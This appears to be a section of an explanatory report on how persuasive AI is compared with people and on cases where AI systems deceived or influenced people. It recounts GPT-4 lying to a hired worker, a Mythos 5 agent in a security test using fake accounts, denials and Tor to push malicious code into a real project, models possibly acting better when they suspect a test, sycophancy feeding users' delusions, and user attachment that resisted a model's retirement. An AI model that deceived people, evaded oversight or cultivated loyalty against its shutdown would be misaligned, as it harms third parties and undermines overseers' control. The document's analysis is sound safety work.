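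The coaching was meant to close this gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily have been chance.

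A few people could be far more persuasive than average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates from the first two experiments was 4 points below the AI's. But each random layperson had only about eight conversations, too few to measure anyone's ability well, so the method pulls every estimate towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, some people scored above the AI, though no more of them than would be expected by chance.

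The results therefore provide no evidence that any human could match these models, but they don't rule it out. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in a thousand new persuaders of any of these kinds would beat the AI, which could still mean many people in a world of 8 billion.

### Why the AI won

The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. At their pace, the debaters would have needed more than eight and a half minutes to write a reply that long, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

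To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write like humans in both respects, with replies of about 51 words that took about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, and the true difference is probably no more than 1.7 points in either direction.

With the limits, participants rated the AI about 12 points lower out of 100 for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They also felt somewhat less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, but they rated the slower AI 7.5 points higher for seeming human.

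Because participants were randomly assigned to the unrestricted or restricted AI, the experiment is good evidence that length and speed together caused the AI's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues think a fast writer persuades more because it can supply more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims generally persuaded more.

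The evidence for that explanation is weaker, because nobody assigned the number of claims at random. The coached debaters also don't fit it well. The reported increase in their claims implies they made fewer than five per conversation, less than half as many as the restricted AI, yet they were just as persuasive. Perhaps they chose better facts, or did something else that made up for making fewer claims. A long, immediate answer may also impress a reader whatever it contains.

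### What passing as human could cost

In this setting, the AI beat the experts by behaving in a way that no human could. An AI trying to pass as human in a live chat would have to give that up, at least partly. In the second experiment, slowing down and writing less reduced the AI's persuasive effect by roughly 30%, from about 14 points to a little under 10. It was still about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, which would be enough for many purposes.

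The experiment doesn't show how persuasive an AI is when people believe it is human. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and asked them only how human it seemed, not which they thought it was. Some participants must have suspected an AI when 300 words of well-organised argument appeared at once, but we don't know how many. The slower AI's higher rating for seeming human doesn't mean it would have passed a Turing test.

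Passing as human might reduce an AI's persuasiveness by more than 30%, because it would have to do more than type at human speed. Judges in the Turing tests often decided that a partner was human because of what it didn't know. An AI arguing about pensions or immigration would therefore have to hold back some of the facts that seem to make it persuasive.

It might also be much lower. People can't tell how long an email took to write, so an AI posing as a colleague could send a long, carefully argued message without arousing suspicion. In a chat, it could claim to be pasting from notes.

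For some requests, passing as human is worth whatever the AI gives up to do it. An employee gives her password to the IT department because she believes the IT department is asking, and no number of facts would substitute for that belief. The AI in the romance-baiting trial won its volunteers' trust while replying at a human pace. The trade-off matters most when an AI has to win a real-time argument with someone who must also believe it is a person.

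### Whether people discount an AI's arguments

An AI could avoid the trade-off by admitting what it is, provided that people would still listen to it.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy. They told some participants that an expert AI wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Those who thought the author was an AI moved about one point less than those who thought it was a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

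The experiment can't rule out that an AI label reduces persuasion by up to 2.9 points, nearly a third of the effect. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had strong opinions, and used messages that relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which may be convincing whoever wrote them. They expect an AI label to reduce persuasion more when messages sound more human. A personal story about a sick child, for example, would lose its force if the reader knew that the author had no child.

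Experiments on conspiracy theories had similar results. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people that tested whether an AI's arguments would work as well if they seemed to come from a human. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that they did. On health, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* concludes that chatbots change people's minds even though people recognise them as AI. *Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of such a conversation, in which the effect persisted through most of the changes.

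Pretending to be a particular sort of person may not help much either. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, GPT-4 wrote political messages for an experiment with 4,955 people. Messages that imitated the language and beliefs of a political party were no more persuasive overall than GPT-4's ordinary messages. GPT-4 did about as well as human experts, and better on some issues.

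These experiments all concern arguments about public questions, which readers can judge without knowing who made them. They suggest that an AI trying to change people's opinions would gain little by posing as a human. They provide much less evidence about requests that depend on a relationship or on somebody's authority.

### Knowing the target, and lying to them

A superintelligence might know a great deal about each person it approached. Researchers disagree on how much this would help. Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent when neither knew anything about the other side. When both received basic demographic information about their opponents, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the humans, so it was apparently better at using that information.

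In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and find conflicting evidence on how much personalisation makes messages more persuasive. One team found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, while earlier experiments led by Hackenburg found only small effects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the teams may have tailored their messages in different ways.

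Tailoring an argument to someone's age and politics also uses much less information than a real manipulator would want. An official's personal history may barely affect her opinion of pensions, but whether she does someone an unusual favour may depend heavily on whether she owes them one. None of these experiments gave an AI that kind of information, so they may understate how well it could manipulate someone if it had years of their correspondence.

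Persuading people with a large number of facts also makes it easier to lie to them. At 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, the AI made one about every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. The accuracy of those claims varied widely in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

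### Telling a model to manipulate

Google DeepMind has tried to measure what manipulation adds to ordinary persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements.

The experiment had three groups of participants. The first group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer the riskier of two funds, and was told to pursue it with specific manipulative techniques. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The second group's model had the same hidden goal but was not told to manipulate anyone, and was told not to deceive. The third group had no conversation and instead read cards that argued for one side.

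The instructions to manipulate made the first model more manipulative. Another language model found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies about public policy, compared with 8.8% of the second model's. But the first model was no better than the second at changing people's beliefs about public policy. It did better on two measures of belief, one in finance and one in health, but the instructions made no significant difference to what people did in any of the three areas.

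The AI's advantage over the cards was also inconsistent. Akbulut and colleagues ran six tests of behaviour, two in each area, such as asking people to sign a petition or give up some of their bonus. The AI did significantly better than the cards in only two of them, which measured willingness to sign a petition and willingness to invest a small bonus in the chosen fund. On health, the model that hadn't been told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening an opinion people already leaned towards.

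These results are evidence against the idea that an AI becomes much more dangerous as soon as it starts using fear and guilt. They are weaker evidence about more serious manipulation, because the researchers couldn't ethically threaten anybody or exploit a real secret, and a model instructed to use a list of techniques may use them clumsily. A manipulator that appealed to guilt only when it would work would do so rarely but succeed often. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used these techniques didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded.

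Results from one country may not hold elsewhere. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments were all about British policies, so their figures are a poor guide to how much the same models would change people's views in India.

### Asking for money

A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier research AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act politically.

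In the fourth experiment, the persuaders tried to persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The humans were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

The AI raised considerably more than the canvassers, by 10.8 pence per £1 bonus in one analysis and 14.7 pence in the revised one. It persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. Participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven methods the researchers asked about, including six it had no instructions to use.

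This is the best evidence so far that AI's advantage extends to action, but the action was small. Participants were deciding what to do with £1 they had just been given, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues report that the firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 real donors, or about £36 each. The canvassers also worked by text, where some of their in-person skills may not have helped.

This experiment didn't test an AI slowed to a human pace, so we can't tell whether the AI would have kept its lead at that speed. It might have if people donated because it sounded warm and made giving easy to imagine. But if its advantage came from telling them more about vaccines and school meals than a canvasser could type, it would probably have lost much of that advantage, as it did in the arguments about policy.

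### How long the effect lasts

The effect on political attitudes mostly wore off. Immediately after the conversation, the AI had moved people 12.9 points further than the control. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, the difference was 1.9 points, about 15% of the original. If the effect had faded at a constant rate, it would have halved every two to four months.

In other experiments, the effect of persuasion faded at different rates. In one on the 2024 American presidential election, about a third of the AI's effect remained after more than a month. The effect was much more lasting in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which GPT-4 Turbo talked to 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory and reduced their belief by about 20%. The reduction was still there two months later. Conspiracy beliefs may be a special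 case, since somebody who learns that the main evidence for a theory is false can't easily unlearn it, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about issues like immigration.

Whether it matters that persuasion fades depends on what the AI wants. Someone who has transferred money or revealed a password can't undo it by changing her mind later. But fading matters a lot for a long project, because helpers the AI persuaded in January might lose most of their enthusiasm by summer.

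The AI could talk to them again with very little effort, but repetition may not add much. In another experiment, 770 people each had four conversations with a language model about subjects such as climate change, and their convictions stayed fairly close to where they had started.

### Paid listeners and missing opponents

The people in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour. Outside a paid study, few people would spend 14 minutes discussing the state pension age with a stranger who messaged them. Researchers asked 3,600 people in Britain and the United States about political outreach, and respondents found openly persuasive outreach less acceptable than informative outreach and more of a threat to their freedom to decide. The figures therefore show what happens once an AI has somebody's attention. Hackenburg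 and colleagues point out that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

An AI assistant that an official already consults all day has less trouble getting that official's attention, but these experiments don't measure how persuasive such a trusted adviser could be.

All the conversations were in text. People might persuade better in person or by video than by typing, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video improved political messages only slightly. Speech would also restrict the AI, because listening to 300 words takes about two minutes and the listener may interrupt, whereas a reader can get through them in a minute or two and skip the dull parts.

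Nobody in these experiments argued the other side, either. In a real campaign, a voter who hears one case will usually hear the opposite case before she votes. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) raise the possibility that the effects will cancel out if both sides use AI. That could happen if the two persuaders were equally good.

That protection works for public questions, which have known opponents, but it wouldn't work for a private request. If an AI asked a technician for an unusual favour, nobody else would be there to argue against it unless she told someone, and a capable AI would give her a reason to keep the request to herself.

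## Deployed AI systems that deceived or influenced people

AI systems have also deceived or influenced people who never agreed to join a persuasion study. These people could ignore a message, ask an awkward question or warn others. Several of the best-documented cases still come from safety tests, because testers keep a full record of what the system did.

### A hired worker and a story about poor eyesight

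In early 2023, before GPT-4's release, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gather resources and keep itself running. During the test, GPT-4 told a worker from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, that it was a person with a vision impairment.

The transcript in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the model had considerable help. The evaluators told it to hire a human to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out software. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and the fake name Mary Brown. A researcher typed and clicked in the browser as the model directed.

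The model offered $20, and the worker opened the account within minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another puzzle and planned to pass it to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker knew how to solve such puzzles. The model asked him for help, and he solved one. He asked only after that, jokingly, whether he was dealing with a robot.

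The model came up with the lie itself, writing in its reasoning that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Nobody had suggested either, but the fake name in its instructions was a strong hint that it wasn't supposed to be honest about its identity.

About five minutes later the worker solved a second puzzle. He may have believed the story, or he may just have been willing to help a paying customer, since he had solved the first puzzle without a story. The attempt still failed because the puzzle had expired by the time the model submitted his answer.

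Shorter accounts left out most of this. Cox, reporting for Vice in 2023, quoted a description that ends with the worker providing the answer, so readers wouldn't learn that the answer came too late. AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* says that GPT-4 posed as a visually impaired person and contacted a worker, but doesn't mention the researcher's help. The transcript is good evidence that a 2023 model would lie to a stranger to finish a task, but it doesn't show that the model could have planned and carried out the deception alone.

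### Fake accounts that pressed a software maintainer

By July 2026 a far more capable model was doing this kind of thing without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had set up a security exercise in which models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so these weren't the versions available to the public.

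In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent mistakenly concluded that it could reach its goal by getting malicious code into a real open-source project, run by people who had nothing to do with the test.

*Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an AI agent's 34-hour attempt to insert malicious code into a software project. The agent studied the maintainers and used their past activity to estimate when its target would be online. It hid the malicious code in a change that also fixed a real bug. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code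 and found nothing wrong, and thanked that account from the first one for its independent check. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* adds that the agent signed one bug report in Danish, apparently to win over a Danish-speaking maintainer.

The maintainer refused the change. The use of an invented supporter resembles the xz case, but Jia Tan had done useful work for two years, while this agent asked a stranger for trust within a day and a half.

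It isn't known whether the maintainer thought the accounts belonged to people, and this hardly affected the outcome, because the bystander opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment and said what it did. We therefore learn little from the case about whether Mythos 5 can pass as human. It does show that the agent could invent a social strategy, keep it up and adapt it when challenged. The strategy failed against people who checked the code instead of judging the person offering it. AISI warns that several attempts failed only narrowly, because human vigilance was all that stopped them.

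Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. That would push a persistent agent to break the rules, but it can't fully explain the violations, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

### Whether the model knew its targets were real

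An agent that deceives someone while it thinks it is playing a game hasn't shown that it would deceive a real person. Mythos 5's reasoning about whether its situation was real was inconsistent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage where it judged that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

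In October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic each published a further analysis of the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't reliably act as intended or respect its limits. The findings make the innocent explanation harder to accept. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, AISI repeatedly gave the model information that its targets were real people outside the test, and it carried on. When asked whether this would cause harm, the model often acknowledged the risk and still went ahead. AISI also found that the model often justified its actions in its reasoning by treating real targets as simulated.

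Neither of the two figures for how often this happens is a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The nine runs also include actions much less serious than the fake accounts.

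The second figure comes from replays, in which Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in the record. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These rates measure how often a model attacks from that point, but not how often it would get there.

The replays suggest that behaviour varies widely between models, which is encouraging. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed they were being tested. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test could behave differently towards a real maintainer.

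The evidence for the incident is fairly strong. GitHub confirmed to AISI that the agents had broken its terms of service. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", an admission against the company's own interest. But nearly everything known about the agent's reasoning comes from AISI and Anthropic, and AISI declined Scientific American's request for interviews about the incident.

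### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI content. The deception was the researchers' idea, not the AI's. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and anyone whose mind changes can award the successful commenter a point called a delta.

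In some comments, the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had consented.

The moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025. They complained to the university and informed the forum's users the next month. Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

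According to a draft of the results, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. No journal has reviewed that claim, so it deserves much less weight than the controlled comparisons by Hackenburg and colleagues. A delta is also easy to give, and people who post there have asked for arguments. The typical human comment may have been a quick remark made with little effort. The draft also provides no evidence that the disguises helped, because none of the AI comments came from an account identified as an AI.

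The experiment is better evidence about passing as human. Over several months, the accounts took part in ordinary arguments with people who hadn't volunteered for a Turing test, and the moderators didn't discover the project on their own. Each account only had to sound like another stranger giving an opinion. Nobody has counted the readers who may have suspected an AI and moved on without saying so.

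There may never be a good version of this study, partly because of its ethical failure. Asking people's permission changes how they read the comments, so avoiding that effect means deceiving them about matters as painful as rape.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Other people have acted on behalf of a chatbot they knew was an AI. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's usual model for more than a year, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

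In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and in about 13% users said their work depended on it. Many people were also angry that OpenAI had taken the choice away from them. Customers who lost a tool they paid for may complain as loudly as those who lost a friend, so the size of the protest overstates how many people loved the model.

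The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. OpenAI changed its decision even though probably only a very small share of users took part in the campaign, even counting those Lai's sample left out because they protested elsewhere or in other languages.

Protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement by six months but didn't prevent it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, so the campaign went on for months. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

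*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users had called GPT-4o a companion and a substitute for a therapist. It also describes a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern in itself. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would benefit from such loyalty.

But these studies give no evidence that GPT-4o aimed for this or asked its users to organise. OpenAI had trained it to give answers that people like, and in April 2025 had to withdraw an update that made it too flattering. Such training could make users devoted to the model without the model having any plan.

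The campaign therefore shows that an AI can have influence without intending to, but it gives less support to the idea that an AI could direct that influence. The users wanted to keep GPT-4o for their own reasons, and posting about it took little effort. We don't know how many would have done something risky, or something they didn't already want to do, at the chatbot's request.

### Personas that get their users to spread them

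Some online reports describe AI personas that reproduce themselves by getting users to copy them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a conversation that shows how this might work. At a user's request, a chatbot wrote a message meant to preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The user pasted the message into many new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior", which may have encouraged the user to continue.

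In this case the user came up with the idea, and the chatbot helped. Each new conversation began with a text telling the chatbot what character to play, so the same character would be expected to appear. An outside observer would see a persona surviving from one chat to the next and a human copying it, but the chatbot needn't have had a goal of surviving.

For a persona to spread on its own, each user who carries it has to recruit more than one other on average. Suppose a persona starts with 1,000 users. If each recruits half a person on average, it reaches about 2,000 people in all and dies out. If each recruits 1.1, the twentieth round alone brings in about 6,700. (These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real one among people.)

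*Mind Viruses* (2026) examines a message posted on a forum for AI agents. It contained a request for every agent that read it to post in a particular section, save the rule in its memory and attach the whole invitation to its future posts. The section filled up, but a cluster of seven bots, all posting at the same rate, had written most of the posts, and the activity soon died down when they stopped. The message had travelled one step at most. It was crude and the agents weren't people, so this doesn't rule out a persona that spreads better. It does show that a message can seem to be spreading widely when a few accounts are producing nearly all the copies.

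### Delusions that develop in conversation with a chatbot

The most disturbing reports concern people who come to hold strange beliefs over long conversations with a chatbot. In another of the chat logs, a user had been discussing whether the AI was conscious and showed it articles and acquaintances' comments against the idea. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others were trying to suppress. A human manipulator might say much the same to cut someone off from their friends.

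The chatbot may have had no such purpose. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) blames sycophancy and argues that even a perfectly rational user could be caught in the spiral. One way this could happen takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that he has made a great discovery. There are ten relevant facts, five of which are twice as likely if he is right and five twice as likely if he is wrong. Taken together, they should leave him at 10%. A chatbot that wants to please mentions only the first five. If he takes them for a fair sample, he is now 78% sure. (The odds go from 1 to 9 to 32 to 9.)

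Everything the chatbot said in that example was true, so forcing chatbots to be truthful, one of the remedies *Sycophantic Chatbots* considers, wouldn't be enough by itself. The user also has no obvious reason to be suspicious, because he hears what he expected to hear.

It's hard to say how common this is. The Human Line Project, which collects reports from people affected, had documented almost 300 cases, but this counts only people who came forward, so it doesn't give a rate. The only large-scale figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

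Neither number measures how many delusions chatbots caused. People with psychosis use ChatGPT too, and some would have become ill without it. To separate those cases from ones a chatbot caused, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use chatbots heavily, and follow them long enough to see who became ill first.

For someone recruiting helpers, the number of people influenced matters more than the percentage, and a tenth of one percent of a huge user base is still many people. But a plot needs people who can do particular jobs reliably, and a person in the middle of a delusion often can't manage their own affairs and is likely to alarm their family. The reports show that today's chatbots can drastically change some people's lives through conversation alone, though mostly in ways that don't benefit anyone, including the chatbot.

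### Hiring people openly

An AI agent can pay people to run ordinary errands without hiding that it is a machine. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, people list their skills, location and hourly rate, and an agent can search the listings and book someone through a software connection.

The TaskRabbit worker opened the account for $20 and solved a puzzle before he asked about robots, which suggests that a disguise adds little to a transaction like this. Nobody tested whether he would have continued if the model had admitted to being a robot. He might have refused, because the puzzle was meant to keep machines out, or he might have taken the money anyway.

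A worker who knows that the client is an AI may still not know what the job is for. An AI agent that split a harmful project into harmless-looking errands therefore wouldn't need to pose as human, though it would have to hide the project's purpose.

Paying people would be harder for an AI acting alone than it was in the 2023 test, where the evaluators supplied the bank card and the account. The AI would need somewhere to keep its money, and banks ask for a legal identity. It could borrow one from a willing human, who would then know at least part of what the AI was doing. Hiring people openly also leaves a trail of bookings and payments that an investigator could follow.

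Sites where AI agents can hire people show that an agent can book a person and that some people are happy to sign up for such work. They don't show that agents are pursuing projects of their own, because a human may well have told the agent to make the booking. They also don't show how many people would accept a job that made them uneasy.

### What incident reports can't show

AISI discovered the Mythos 5 incident because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. Before the team noticed, the agent had been arguing in public with real people, one of whom had called its code malicious, and nobody at AISI had been watching. An agent that avoided Tor might have finished its campaign before anyone at AISI looked at the records.

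Incident reports, like the record of famous cons, leave out the successes that nobody noticed. If the maintainer had accepted the change, he would have seen a fixed bug and a helpful contributor, and there might have been no complaint to report.

Most failed attempts also go unrecorded, because a maintainer who closes a pushy message from an unknown account can't tell that an AI sent it and has no particular place to report it.

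A developer can do better by searching its own records, but it can still miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which the company's models had reached real systems without permission. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026. The company found that one only in August, while preparing files for an outside evaluator.

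Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about incidents that leave technical traces such as web addresses, but a conversation in which a model slowly wins someone's trust would contain few such traces. The scan also relied on one of Anthropic's own models to judge the conduct of others, so the result would be less reassuring if the models shared a blind spot or covered for one another, though there is no evidence that they did.

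Even this kind of search is impossible when a system's operators keep no records or won't share them, including the criminals who already use AI. Reported incidents will probably rise as more organisations look for them, even if the behaviour doesn't become more common.
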